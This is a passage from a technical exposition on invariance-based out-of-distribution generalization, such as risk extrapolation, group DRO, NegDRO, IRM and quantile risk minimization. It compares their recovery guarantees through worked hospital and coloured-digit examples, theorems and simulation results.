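| 90% and 80% | −0.300 and −0.225 | −3 and 4 | 3 |
| 90% and 60% | −0.300 and −0.075 | −1/3 and 4/3 | 1/3 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.300 and 0.300 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 |

In each row, the cancelling weights produce an environment with 50% colour agreement. This environment is a valid distribution, and the log loss is convex in $a$ and $b$, so passing the test is sufficient for recovery in this task. With agreements of 90% and 10%, group DRO recovers the shape predictor without extrapolation. When colour is correlated with the label in the same direction in both training environments, extrapolation has to go further the more similar the environments are.

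This example is favourable because the gradients are zero in every coordinate but one. In general, the affine combinations of $m$ gradients span at most $m-1$ dimensions, so in a model with many parameters they usually do not include zero. With two environments, they can include zero only if both gradients lie on a single line through zero.

V-REx generally cannot recover the invariant predictor exactly at any finite β, because the gradient of its penalty vanishes when the risks are equal. At an equal-risk predictor, the gradient of the objective is therefore $\sum_e g_e$, the sum of the environments' risk gradients. Such a predictor can be a stationary point at finite β only if it is already stationary for the average training risk, in which case no penalty was needed. For the digits with 90% and 80% agreement, V-REx leaves a colour coefficient of about $187/\beta$ when β is large, or roughly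 0.02 at β = 10,000. This error is harmless in practice, but exact recovery requires an infinite penalty. The standard-deviation version avoids this limitation. With two environments, it matches MM-REx at κ = 2α + 1, so it recovers the shape predictor at κ = 7.

### Passing the test without recovering the cause

A change to the laboratory example shows why convexity matters. Suppose that the machine in the second hospital responds half as strongly to the illness:

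$$X_2 \leftarrow c_e Y + N(0,s), \qquad c_1 = 1, \quad c_2 = \tfrac12.$$

The noise variance $s$ is now the same in both hospitals. At the causal predictor, the derivative of the risk with respect to the weight on $X_2$ is $-2c_e$, or −2 and −1. Weights of −1 and 2 cancel these, so the causal predictor passes the test at α = 1. For a predictor $aX_1 + bX_2$, the corresponding weighted risk is

$$2R_2 - R_1 = 1 + (1-a)^2 + (s-1)b^2.$$

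If $s = 2$, the only minimum is at $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, and MM-REx with α = 1 returns the causal predictor exactly. If $s = 0.5$, the last term is negative and the causal predictor is a saddle point. The predictor $\tfrac57X_1 + \tfrac67X_2$ has a risk of 0.71 in both hospitals, compared with 1 for the causal predictor. Because its risks are equal, its MM-REx objective stays at 0.71 however large α is. Recovery is impossible with the more precise machine because a non-causal predictor can use that precision to lower its risk while keeping its risks equal across the hospitals.

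### Added noise never cancels

Unlike changing the machine's response, adding noise to its readings does not change the gradients. For squared error, the gradient at the causal predictor is $-2\,\mathbb{E}_e[X N_Y]$, where $N_Y$ is the noise in $Y$. An *additive intervention* adds a random shift to the equations for some inputs. If the shift is uncorrelated with $N_Y$, it does not affect $\mathbb{E}_e[X N_Y]$, so every environment has the same gradient $g$. The weights add up to 1, so the weighted gradient is also $g$ for any α.

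Therefore, no finite α recovers the causal predictor exactly unless $g$ is zero, in which case least squares on the pooled data already returns it. In the original laboratory example, the derivative with respect to the weight on $X_2$ is −2 at every noise level, so $1/(3+\alpha)$ never reaches zero.

*Causal Invariance Learning via Efficient Optimization of a Nonconvex Objective* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes how an older method, Causal Dantzig, solves for the coefficients at which the gradients of two environments are equal. This requires only one system of linear equations and no penalty, but the system has a unique solution only if the interventions affect every input.

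### Three fixed values for every input

The two recovery theorems in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* concern the limiting problem, where MM-REx or V-REx selects the lowest-risk predictor among those whose risk is exactly equal across the training environments. Both theorems assume that the inputs $X$ include all the direct causes of $Y$ and that the environments differ only by interventions on $X$. They also assume that $Y$ is equally hard to predict at every input, a condition called *homoskedasticity*.

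The first theorem applies to linear structural equations and squared error. If, for every input, three environments each fix that input at a different value, then the causal predictor is the only linear predictor with equal risks.

The proof works backwards from the last mistake in the causal order. Let $d_i$ be the difference between the causal coefficient of $X_i$ and the predictor's coefficient, so that the prediction error is $\sum_i d_iX_i + N_Y$. If the predictor is not causal, some $d_i$ are not zero. Among those inputs, choose one, $X_j$, that does not influence any of the others, directly or indirectly. Write $Z$ for the rest of the error, $\sum_{i\ne j}d_iX_i + N_Y$. Fixing $X_j$ at a value $x$ leaves $Z$ unchanged, and the risk becomes

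$$d_j^2x^2 + 2d_j\,\mathbb{E}[Z]\,x + \mathbb{E}[Z^2].$$

Since $d_j$ is nonzero by the choice of $X_j$, this is a quadratic in $x$ and takes any given value at most twice, so three different values of $x$ cannot all give the same risk. Two values may not be enough, because if $Z$ has mean zero, fixing $X_j$ at 1 and at −1 gives the same risk whatever $d_j$ is.

Krueger and colleagues adapt this argument from invariant causal prediction, an earlier method that requires the whole distribution of prediction errors to match across environments. They show that matching the average squared error is sufficient. The number of environments required grows only in proportion to the number of inputs, but a model with 100 inputs still needs 300 experiments.

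Interventions of this kind also suit extrapolation at a finite α. Suppose that two machines measure the illness, giving $X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$ and $X_3 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1)$, and that nine environments each fix one of $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$ at 1, 2 or 3. Fixing a reading cuts its link with $Y$, so the derivative of the risk with respect to that reading's weight is zero at the causal predictor. The derivative for any reading that isn't fixed is still −2.

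| Environment | Derivative for $X_1$ | Derivative for $X_2$ | Derivative for $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X_1$ fixed | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| $X_2$ fixed | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| $X_3$ fixed | 0 | −2 | 0 |

No non-negative weights cancel these, because each reading is informative in some environment and misleading in none. Group DRO therefore keeps some weight on the readings. Its solution is $0.91X_1 + 0.09X_2 + 0.09X_3$. Negative weights do cancel them: add the environments where $X_2$ and $X_3$ are fixed, and subtract one where $X_1$ is. With the two readings fixed at 3 and $X_1$ fixed at 1, the weighted risk of $aX_1 + b_2X_2 + b_3X_3$ is

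$$1 + (1-a)^2 + 11(b_2^2+b_3^2) - 2(b_2+b_3)^2.$$

The last term never exceeds $4(b_2^2+b_3^2)$ in absolute value, so the expression has a single minimum, at the causal predictor. MM-REx returns this predictor exactly at α = 1. Extrapolation here recovers a predictor that no reweighting with non-negative weights could.

### All interventions at once

The second theorem does not assume linearity. It applies to any structural causal model and any *strictly proper scoring rule*, a loss for predicted probabilities whose expected value is lowest only at the true distribution. Log loss is an example. If the training environments include every possible intervention on $X$, the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk predicts, at every input $x$, the distribution that the structural equation gives for $Y$.

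The causal predictor qualifies because homoskedasticity makes its expected loss the same at every input, and so in every environment. Any other predictor differs from it at some input $x$, and one of the environments fixes all the inputs at $x$. The causal predictor gives the true distribution of $Y$ there, so the other predictor has a strictly higher risk in that environment.

Krueger and colleagues intend this result only to provide insight, since the set of environments is infinite. They add that even on this set, ordinary training would not generally find the causal predictor, because the solution it finds depends on how much data each environment contributes.

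However, the same argument works for group DRO. The causal predictor has the same risk in every environment, and every other predictor has higher risk in at least one, so the causal predictor also minimizes the largest risk. When the training data already contain every intervention, extrapolation is unnecessary. The theorem therefore supports worst-case training in general but gives no reason to prefer negative weights.

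### NegDRO: when two environments are enough

NegDRO, the version of MM-REx for linear regression, has a more practical guarantee. Wang and colleagues use the same linear model as DRIG but do not allow interventions on $Y$. The input noise is the sum of a part shared by all environments and a shift $\delta_e$ uncorrelated with that part. Hidden variables may again affect both the inputs and $Y$.

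Let $\Delta_e = \mathbb{E}[\delta_e\delta_e^\top]$ be the matrix of second moments of the shifts. The condition for recovery is that there are two separate groups of environments, $A$ and $B$, and non-negative weights adding up to 1 within each, such that

$$\sum_{e\in A} w_e\Delta_e \;\succ\; \sum_{e\in B} v_e\Delta_e.$$

The symbol $\succ$ means that the shifts on the left have a strictly larger mean square in every direction. When this holds, the causal predictor is the only one with equal risks. The groups and weights must exist, but nobody has to know them.

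A formula for the risk makes this easy to prove. For a predictor with coefficients $\beta$, let $u = G(\beta-\beta^*)$, where $\beta^*$ contains the causal coefficients and $G$ is an invertible matrix that depends on the structural equations. Then

$$R_e(\beta) = \sigma_Y^2 + 2h^\top u + u^\top(H+\Delta_e)u,$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the noise in $Y$. The vector $h$ and the matrix $H$, which has no negative eigenvalues, are the same in every environment. Only $u^\top\Delta_e u$ varies. If the risks are equal, so are these terms, and their weighted averages over $A$ and $B$ must be equal too. But the condition makes the average over $A$ strictly larger unless $u = 0$, which means $\beta = \beta^*$.

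Two environments satisfy the condition, for any number of inputs, if one has larger shifts than the other in every direction, as when every instrument in one hospital has extra independent noise. The theorem with fixed values needed three environments per input because each of its interventions affected only one equation. A shift in the mean gives information about only one direction, so two environments that differ by such a shift satisfy the condition only when there is a single input.

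An average of environments can dominate even when no single environment does. Wang and colleagues give an example with three inputs and three environments, where the shifts have mean squares (3, 3, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 1). Averaging the first two environments gives a mean square of 1.5 for every input, which exceeds the third environment's 1.

### One faulty machine per hospital

The environments in their example of a failure look almost as varied. Each of the three shifts a different input, with a mean square of 1. Any weighted average of one group has a zero for some input that the other group shifts, so the condition fails. By the risk formula, the risks are equal whenever $u_1^2 = u_2^2 = u_3^2$, which is true along four lines through the causal predictor, so equal risks don't single it out.

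Suppose the only inputs are three readings, all effects of the illness $Y$, which has mean zero and variance 1. Each reading is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1, and each hospital has a different faulty machine that adds further noise of variance 1 to its reading. The causal predictor then gives every reading a weight of zero and has a risk of 1. A predictor with a weight of 3/13 on every reading also has equal risks across hospitals, because each fault affects the risk by the same amount, but its risk is only 0.31. The MM-REx objective is therefore lower for this predictor than for the causal one at every α. But if the additional noise in one machine later rises to a variance of 100, this predictor's risk becomes 5.6.

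Adding a fourth hospital with no faulty machine would solve the problem. Equal risks would then require that no fault increase the risk, which forces every weight to zero. An unperturbed environment can therefore be more useful than another experiment. Wang and colleagues prove that, when each environment shifts at most one input, their condition is also necessary for the causal predictor to be the only one with equal risks.

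### When only the effects of the outcome vary

NegDRO does not require the equal-risk predictor to be unique, because it also minimizes the risk. In the original laboratory example, the exposure $X_1$ has the same distribution in both hospitals, so the uniqueness condition fails. The predictor $aX_1$ has equal risks in the two hospitals for every $a$, but the risk is lowest at $a = 1$, which gives the causal predictor.

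Wang and colleagues weaken this condition for models without hidden variables. The shifts in the direct effects of $Y$ must vary enough across environments and be uncorrelated with the shifts in the other inputs. The other inputs may stay the same everywhere. The hospitals that differed only in exposure did not meet the first requirement, which is why MM-REx kept half its weight on the effect there at every α.

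A simulation compared NegDRO with DRIG and Causal Dantzig. The model had four inputs, one of which was an effect of $Y$, and two environments with 10,000 samples each. The second environment added noise of variance 2 to the effect of $Y$. The noise it added to the other three inputs was zero, small or moderate, depending on the case. NegDRO's estimates approached the causal coefficients in all three cases as the extrapolation bound grew. DRIG and Causal Dantzig succeeded only in the moderate-noise case. In the other two cases, DRIG got worse as its strength parameter increased.

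This gap must come from sampling error. With unlimited data, NegDRO and DRIG have the same objective here at matching strengths, since one of the two environments has the least noise. In a finite sample, the first environment can look slightly noisier in a direction where nothing changed. DRIG always subtracts the first environment's risk, so moving in that direction lowers its objective when the strength is large. NegDRO puts its positive weight on whichever environment has the higher risk, so its objective cannot fall below the largest training risk.

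### How quickly the solution approaches the causal predictor

At a finite α, NegDRO's distance from the causal coefficients is at most of order $1/(1+\alpha m)$ if the stronger condition holds. The proof compares two values of the MM-REx objective $F_\alpha$. At the causal predictor it is $\sigma_Y^2$. For any other predictor, choosing particular mixture weights $w_e$ instead of the worst ones gives a lower bound. After division by $1+\alpha m$, the risk formula turns this bound into

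$$\frac{F_\alpha(\beta)}{1+\alpha m} \;\ge\; \frac{\sigma_Y^2 + 2h^\top u}{1+\alpha m} + \lambda\|u\|^2.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the difference between the weighted average $\sum_e w_e\Delta_e$ and the plain average of the $\Delta_e$. Wang and colleagues show that some choice of weights makes $\lambda$ positive exactly when the original condition holds. The solution's objective cannot be higher than $\sigma_Y^2$, so

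$$\|u\| \;\le\; \frac{2\|h\|}{\lambda(1+\alpha m)}.$$

The gradient at the causal predictor is $2G^\top h$, so the bound is proportional to the common gradient that prevents exact recovery. If this gradient is zero, the solution is the causal predictor at every α.

The factor $\lambda$ measures how much the environments differ in the direction where they differ least. If their differences in that direction shrink tenfold, $\alpha$ must be roughly ten times larger for the same guarantee. The number of environments matters less than it appears to from the formula. Listing each environment twice would double $m$ and nearly halve the bound without adding information, because the same $\alpha$ would then expand the mixture set more.

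In a simulation with four environments and 20,000 samples in each, the distance fell roughly as $0.09/(1+4\alpha) + 0.05$. The constant 0.05 is probably due to sampling error. When only the effects of $Y$ vary, the guaranteed rate is much slower, of order $(\alpha m)^{-1/4}$. The distance may shrink faster than this guarantee, since in the laboratory example it is $\sqrt2/(3+\alpha)$.

### From the worst case to a high quantile

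Neither theory says how large α should be for a given level of safety. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, replace the worst case with a probability. They assume that the training and test environments are independent draws from one population of environments, so that a predictor's risk in a new environment is a random quantity. *Quantile risk minimization* chooses a level $\tau$, such as 0.9, and solves

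$$\min_{f,\,t} \; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_e\big(R_e(f) \le t\big) \ge \tau.$$

The solution minimizes the $\tau$-quantile of risk across environments, which is the smallest value that the risk does not exceed in a fraction $\tau$ of them. This quantile is the median risk at $\tau = 0.5$ and the worst-case risk at $\tau = 1$, ignoring environments of probability zero.

In the laboratory example, the risk of any linear predictor never falls as the noise level $s$ rises, so the 90% quantile of the risk is the risk at the 90% quantile of $s$. If 90% of hospitals have machines with a noise level of at most 10, the solution puts a weight of 1/11 on the reading. MM-REx with α = 8 gives the same predictor, but the justification here is based on how common noisy machines are.

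With only $m$ training risks, the population of risks has to be estimated. Using the observed risks alone would make the largest training risk the upper limit, as in group DRO. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit a smooth distribution whose right tail extends past the largest observed risk. One option is a normal distribution, for which the quantile is

$$\bar R + z_\tau s_R,$$

where $s_R$ is the standard deviation of the training risks and $z_\tau$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution. This is the standard-deviation objective from earlier with $\kappa = z_\tau$. The other option is kernel smoothing, which spreads each observed risk into a small bell curve.

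As $\tau$ approaches 1, $z_\tau$ goes to infinity, which forces the risks to be equal. Eastwood and colleagues prove that the solution converges to the equal-risk predictor with the lowest risk, if an equal-risk predictor with finite risks exists. For kernel smoothing, the result also requires a suitable rule for choosing the kernel width.

They then give a condition for that predictor to be causal. It requires a linear equation for $Y$ but, unlike the first REx theorem, places no such restriction on the equations for the inputs. Let $x = \beta^*-\beta$ be the error in the coefficients. For variables with mean zero, the predictor's risk exceeds that of the causal predictor by

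$$x^\top\mathbb{E}_e[XX^\top]x + 2x^\top\mathbb{E}_e[XN_Y].$$

The condition is that only $x = 0$ makes this quantity the same in every environment and no greater than zero. This nearly restates the conclusion, since it directly requires that no other equal-risk predictor does as well. The condition is useful because the same calculation covers many kinds of intervention. For instance, it confirms recovery in the original laboratory example and rules it out for the half-strength machine with a noise variance of 0.5.

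Eastwood and colleagues tested the method on a version of the laboratory model with 1,000 environments, drawing the noise level of $X_2$ at random for each one. The solution for each $\tau$ had the lowest risk at the matching quantile of the true distribution, and the coefficients approached the causal ones as $\tau$ approached 1. Using fewer environments made the estimated quantiles less accurate.

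The probabilities lose their meaning when there are only a few environments. For the coloured digits, the earlier threshold of κ = 2 with error rates corresponds to a $\tau$ of about 0.977. With log loss, complete independence from colour requires $z_\tau = 7$, a failure probability of about one in a trillion. Two environments cannot support such a claim, so here $\tau$ is just another way to set the penalty. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that the interpretation of $\tau$ is less precise when environments are few.

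They also concede that environments are rarely independent draws, since hospitals share suppliers and funders. They suggest collecting the data in a way that makes the assumption closer to true, for example by picking 100 American hospitals at random, training on their records and deploying the model across the country. Even then, the model can fail badly in one hospital out of ten at a level of 90%.

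## When environments differ in difficulty: noisy outcomes and shifted inputs

Equal risk points to the causal predictor only if that predictor is equally accurate in every environment. This was true in the laboratory example, where the two hospitals differed only in the noise of $X_2$. Suppose instead that the machines are equally good, but unmeasured causes make the illness more variable in the second hospital:

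$$X_1 \leftarrow N(0,1), \qquad Y \leftarrow X_1 + N(0,v), \qquad X_2 \leftarrow Y + N(0,1).$$

The outcome noise $v$ is 1 in the first hospital and 2 in the second. Eastwood and colleagues call such environments *domain-heteroskedastic*, meaning that $Y$ is more predictable in some than in others.

### Extrapolating towards noisier outcomes

The best predictors again have the form $(1-b)X_1 + bX_2$, now with risk $v(1-b)^2 + b^2$. The second hospital has the higher risk unless $b = 1$, so the worst case for MM-REx puts a weight of $1+\alpha$ on it and $-\alpha$ on the first. This gives the risk at $v = 2+\alpha$, and the minimizer is

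$$b = \frac{2+\alpha}{3+\alpha}.$$

As α grows, $b$ approaches 1, and MM-REx ends up using only the effect $X_2$. The last two columns of the table show what happens if one kind of noise later rises to 10 while the other is 1.

| Predictor | $b$ | Risks in training | Outcome noise 10 | $X_2$ noise 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled least squares | 0.6 | 0.52 and 0.68 | 1.96 | 3.76 |
| Group DRO | 2/3 | 0.56 and 0.67 | 1.56 | 4.56 |
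| MM-REx, α = 8 | 10/11 | 0.83 and 0.84 | 0.91 | 8.27 |
| $X_2$ alone | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Causal predictor | 0 | 1 and 2 | 10 | 1 |

MM-REx protects against the kind of variation present in the training environments. It is minimax-optimal among linear predictors for outcome noise up to $2+\alpha$, and $X_2$ is the better predictor when the outcome is very noisy. But if the machine deteriorates, the extrapolation raises the risk from 4.56 under group DRO to 8.27. DRIG returns the same predictor when its strength is set to match, because the first hospital has the least noise.

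In most real data both kinds of noise vary. If the outcome noise rises by $\Delta_Y$ from the first hospital to the second and the noise in $X_2$ by $\Delta_2$, the weight on $X_2$ approaches

$$\frac{\Delta_Y}{\Delta_Y + \Delta_2}$$

as α grows. With $\Delta_Y = 0.1$ and $\Delta_2 = 1$ the limit is 1/11, so a slight difference in outcome noise does limited damage when the inputs vary much more. No predictor has equal risks in this case, because both kinds of noise push the second hospital's risk up.

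### What invariant risk minimization holds equal

IRM requires one final predictor to be optimal in every environment, however much individual outcomes scatter around the prediction, but it does not compare risks across environments.

For linear predictors with coefficients $\beta$, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to $\beta^\top \nabla R_e(\beta) = 0$ in every environment. With squared error, the condition is

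$$\mathbb{E}_e[f(X)\,(Y - f(X))] = 0,$$

so the prediction must be uncorrelated with its own error when the variables have mean zero. For $aX_1 + bX_2$ in the two hospitals, writing $c = a+b$, it becomes

$$c + bv = c^2 + b^2(v+1).$$

Subtracting the equation at $v = 1$ from the one at $v = 2$ gives $b = b^2$, so $b$ is 0 or 1. If $b = 1$, then $c^2 - c + 1 = 0$, which has no real solution. If $b = 0$, then $c$ must be 0 or 1, so only the zero predictor and $X_1$ satisfy both equations. $X_1$ has the lower risk, so IRM recovers the causal predictor from the same data that lead MM-REx to $X_2$.

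The same calculation for other changes gives the following results. Each noise level is 1 in both hospitals, except where it is stated to rise to 2 in the second.

| What rises from 1 to 2 | MM-REx as α grows | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in $X_2$ | $X_1$ | $X_1$ |
| Noise in $Y$ | $X_2$ | $X_1$ |
| Noise in both | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ |
| Variance of $X_1$ | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ | $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ |

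IRM has an advantage only in the second row. In the last two rows, the least-squares coefficients happen to be the same in both hospitals, so we cannot tell from the training data that they are unstable.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* attributes the difference to the methods' assumptions. Risk extrapolation needs the whole distribution of $Y$ given its causes to stay the same, while IRM needs only the average to stay the same. Krueger and colleagues think a suitable version of their method might work under the weaker assumption, but they do not consider it overly restrictive to forbid interventions on $Y$.

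### The simulations

Krueger and colleagues compared the two methods on linear models that Arjovsky and colleagues had designed. These models have the same causal structure as the hospitals, but $X_1$ and $X_2$ each have ten dimensions and the coefficients are random. The three training environments use parameters of 0.2, 2 and 5 for the noise in either $Y$ or $X_2$. Some versions add a hidden variable that influences $X_1$, $X_2$ and $Y$, and some replace the inputs with a rotated mixture of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

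The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated coefficients, averaged over seven trials, for the version with no hidden variable or rotation. The true coefficients on $X_2$ are zero.

| What varies | Method | Error for $X_1$ | Error for $X_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in $X_2$ | IRM | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| | Risk extrapolation | 0.001 | 0.008 |
| | Risk extrapolation minus variance of $Y$ | 0.816 | 1.417 |
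| Noise in $Y$ | IRM | 0.005 | 0.103 |
| | Risk extrapolation | 0.039 | 19.152 |
| | Risk extrapolation minus variance of $Y$ | 0.771 | 1.036 |

When the noise in $X_2$ varied, IRM and risk extrapolation both came close to the causal coefficients, and adding the hidden variable changed little. When the outcome noise varied, risk extrapolation put large weights on the effects of $Y$. With rotated inputs, its error for the causal coefficients was 7.76, compared with 0.04 for IRM.

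In the one-dimensional case, if $X_2 \leftarrow wY + \text{noise}$ and only the outcome noise varies across environments, equal risk requires a weight of $1/w$ on $X_2$ and none on $X_1$. The weight on $X_2$ is therefore large when $Y$ has a weak effect on it.

(The text of *Invariant Risk Minimization* attaches its labels for the two noise settings the other way round. Krueger and colleagues' reading is the one that agrees with their derivation.)

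These conditions favour IRM, since the models are linear and the environments differ a lot. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) shows that in non-linear models both approaches can accept a predictor that is not invariant. The paper constructs such a predictor, which agrees with the best invariant predictor on all but a fraction $p$ of the training inputs. With a loss of 0 or 1 per example, the risk can vary between environments only on that fraction, so the variance of the risks is at most $p^2/4$. For $p = 0.01$ this bound is 0.000025, so the V-REx penalty barely changes however the predictor behaves on the inputs that are rare in training.

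### Subtracting a baseline for difficulty

If some environments are harder than others, a possible remedy is to subtract a measure of difficulty from each risk before extrapolating. In the simulations, subtracting the variance of $Y$, as in maximin effects, did not work.

Oddly, this correction works in the two hospitals. The variance of $Y$ is $1+v$, so the causal predictor's corrected risk is $v - (1+v) = -1$ in both. MM-REx applied to the corrected risks returns exactly the causal predictor whenever $\alpha \ge 1$.

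The correction works because the exposure $X_1$ has the same variance in both hospitals, so the variance of $Y$ differs only by the outcome noise. In Arjovsky and colleagues' original example, the variance of $X_1$ changes too. Subtracting the variances of $Y$, 20 and 40, from the causal predictor's risks of 10 and 20 leaves −10 and −20, which are still unequal. Predicting zero has a risk equal to the variance of $Y$, so its corrected risk is zero in every environment. When α exceeds 1, MM-REx prefers this useless predictor to the causal one.

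The correction can also do harm when only the inputs vary. The causal predictor's risks are then already equal, and subtracting unequal variances makes them unequal. Because the simulations extend this example, this is probably why the correction raised both errors when the noise in $X_2$ varied.

Regret is a predictor's risk in an environment minus the lowest risk achievable there. Freni and colleagues show that using regret instead of risk in worst-case training removes the effect of unequal noise if the noise is what remains after using all the inputs and the allowed predictors include each environment's regression function. The regret in each environment is then the average squared distance between the predictor and that environment's regression function, so it does not depend on the noise variance.

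But the outcome noise in the hospitals does not meet this description, because $X_2$ contains part of it. More outcome noise makes $X_2$ more useful, which changes the regression function. The best achievable risk is $v/(1+v)$, or 0.5 and 0.67 in the two hospitals, so the causal predictor's regrets are still unequal, at 0.5 and 1.33. MM-REx applied to regrets gives $b = 0.59$ at every α, because this predictor has equal regrets in the two hospitals. If the $X_2$ noise rises to 10, this predictor's risk is 3.67, which is far better than the 8.27 from extrapolating raw risks with α = 8 but hardly better than pooled least squares.

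Using regret also worsens the result in the case that raw risk handles well. When only the $X_2$ noise rises from 1 to 2, the causal predictor has equal risks in the two environments but regrets of 0.5 and 0.33. Extrapolating the regrets then gives $b = 0.41$ instead of moving $b$ toward zero.

The correct baseline is the outcome noise $v$, but that is the risk of the causal predictor, which the method is meant to find. Arjovsky and colleagues note that environment-specific baselines would also let them drop their upper limit on outcome noise at test time. This also requires knowing the baselines, which is difficult in practice.

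### Noise that depends on the input

Outcome noise can differ between environments even if nobody touches the equation for $Y$. Suppose that severity varies more among heavily exposed patients:

$$Y \leftarrow X_1 + X_1\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim N(0,1).$$

At $X_1 = x$, the noise has variance $x^2$, so its average variance equals the variance of $X_1$. If the hospitals differ only by an intervention on the input $X_1$, which has variance 1 in the first and 2 in the second, the causal predictor's risks are again 1 and 2. For predictors of the form $(1-b)X_1 + bX_2$, every risk is the same as in the first table's training data, so MM-REx again returns $b = (2+\alpha)/(3+\alpha)$.

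This is why both REx recovery theorems assume that $Y$ is equally hard to predict at every input. Krueger and colleagues say one could instead assume that the input distribution never changes, but that this is hard to justify when environments come from interventions on inputs.

In classification, the condition can fail when some inputs are more ambiguous than others. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) shows that an invariant predictor's log loss in an environment equals the average entropy of the label given the invariant features, a measure of how uncertain the label remains. Suppose shape indicates the correct label for 95% of sharp pictures and 75% of blurred ones. The entropies are then 0.20 and 0.56. If 20% of the pictures are blurred in one environment and 60% in another, the same predictor has a risk of 0.27 in the first and 0.42 in the second, although the relation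 between picture and label is the same in both. The coloured-digit task avoids this problem by flipping 25% of the labels for every digit.

### When evening out the risks is the right answer

Unequal risks can also mean that the model is neglecting inputs that could become common. Krueger and colleagues give an example with two types of input, costly and cheap. A model that cannot tell them apart must choose the probability $p$ of answering "cheap". If a share $q$ of the inputs are costly, its risk is

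$$R_q(p) = (1-p)(1-q)u + pqw,$$

where $u$ is the loss from calling a cheap input costly, and $w$ the loss from calling a costly input cheap. At $p = u/(u+w)$ the risk is $uw/(u+w)$ whatever $q$ is. No other choice of $p$ has a lower worst case over all possible shares.

Take $u = 1$ and $w = 4$, with 5% costly inputs in one training environment and 10% in the other.

| Rule | 5% costly | 10% costly | 50% costly | All costly |
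|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "cheap" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 4.00 |
| Answer "cheap" 20% of the time | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Always answer "costly" | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

Ordinary training and group DRO both produce the rule that always answers "cheap". Group DRO would find the mixed rule only if the training environments had shares of costly inputs on both sides of 20%, where all three rules have the same risk. MM-REx finds the mixed rule once α exceeds 2, because its ambiguity set then extends past 20%. The set also includes negative shares of costly inputs, but these do not affect the solution, just as impossible colour agreements did not affect it in the digits example.

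IRM would not help when only the distribution of inputs changes. The average outcome given all the inputs is then the same in every environment, so the full set of inputs passes IRM's test and ordinary training already satisfies it. Krueger and colleagues combine the two kinds of change in a small example with three input values. At one value, the frequency of each label varies between environments. The relative frequency of the other two values also varies. Both IRM and risk extrapolation would lead the model to predict 50% at the unstable value, but only risk extrapolation would make a model of limited capacity divide that capacity equally between the other two values instead of favouring the more common one.

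The mixed rule protects against the shift, but if the shift never comes, it does worse than always answering "cheap", with two to four times the training risk. This trade-off depends on the model's limits, since a model that could recognize costly inputs would make no errors in any environment.

Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that risk extrapolation cannot distinguish underfitting from inherent noise. Either can make the risk high in one environment, but more effort there helps only with underfitting. When the cause is noise, the method may equalize the risks by making predictions worse where they could have been good. Their tests on coloured digits include shifts in the inputs that favour risk extrapolation over IRM.

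### Synthetic environments from a single data set

Yang and colleagues build synthetic environments from a candidate predictor. Each environment contains the examples whose predicted value is at most some threshold. They compare the average squared error, or risk, in each environment with that of the whole data set. The risks are equal at every threshold exactly when the expected squared error is the same at every predicted value.

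To turn this into a penalty, they square the discrepancy at each threshold and average over the distribution of predicted values. If $F = f(X)$ is the prediction and $\bar R$ the overall risk, the penalty is

$$T(f) = \int \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-F)^2\,\mathbf{1}\{F \le t\}\big] - \bar R\,\Pr(F \le t)\Big)^2 dP_F(t).$$

For example, if the expected squared error is 1 for the lower half of the predictions and 3 for the upper half, then $\bar R = 2$ and $T(f) = 1/12$. Training minimizes $\bar R + \lambda T(f)$.

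This objective is also a worst case over reweighted data. The weights can depend on each example's predicted value, but the worst case penalizes weights that vary sharply, and a larger λ reduces that penalty. As with risk extrapolation, equality can require negative weights. With probability distributions alone, the penalized risk is an upper bound on the worst case. The bound is exact when $\lambda \le 1/(4\sqrt{T(f)})$, a threshold of 0.87 in the example.

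The causal predictor passes the test if the noise in $Y$ is independent of the causal prediction. This is weaker than independence from all the inputs, so the inputs may include effects of $Y$, and the noise may depend on an input that is independent of the causal prediction. But the assumption rules out the model in which severity varies more at higher exposure. In that model, the causal predictor's mean squared error at a predicted value $x$ is $x^2$, so a strong penalty rejects it. Yang and colleagues prove that when their assumptions fail, the method approaches the predictors with the lowest risk among those whose expected error is constant, and these need not be causal.

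One test of the method used a linear model, $Y = 2X_1 + \varepsilon$ and $X_2 = 0.5Y + \text{noise}$, in which each noise term clusters around two values. With this noise, the error of a predictor that uses $X_2$ depends on its predicted value, whereas the error of least squares in the Gaussian laboratory model does not. Least squares had a mean squared error of 2.86 on data like the training data, and between 8.93 and 13.86 after three changes to the equation for $X_2$. With $\lambda = 10^6$, the penalized predictor nearly matched the causal one, and its error stayed between 4.01 and 4.03 throughout.

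In a second version, an observed variable shifted $X_2$ slightly and defined the environments. The largest error over the same three changes was 12.68 for DRIG, 6.56 for anchor regression, and 4.22 for the new method, which did not use the observed variable. Each method used the setting that gave the best test results, so these are best-case errors rather than what a user would get in practice.

With several real environments, Yang and colleagues compute the penalty separately in each one and average the results. The expected error must then be constant within each environment but can differ between environments, which is necessary because the hospitals have different outcome noise. For linear predictors and Gaussian data, their condition requires the prediction to be uncorrelated with its own error in every environment. This is the same equation as IRM's, so $X_1$ is the only predictor that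 satisfies it in both hospitals, apart from the constant prediction of zero, which Yang and colleagues exclude. Like IRM, the condition also fails to rule out $\tfrac12X_1 + \tfrac12X_2$ when only the exposure varies.

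## Optimization, sample size and the choice of how far to extrapolate

The predictors compared so far are exact minimizers computed from unlimited data. An actual algorithm has to search for the minimizer using estimated risks. Negative weights can complicate that search, and they amplify the errors in the estimates.

### A second minimum

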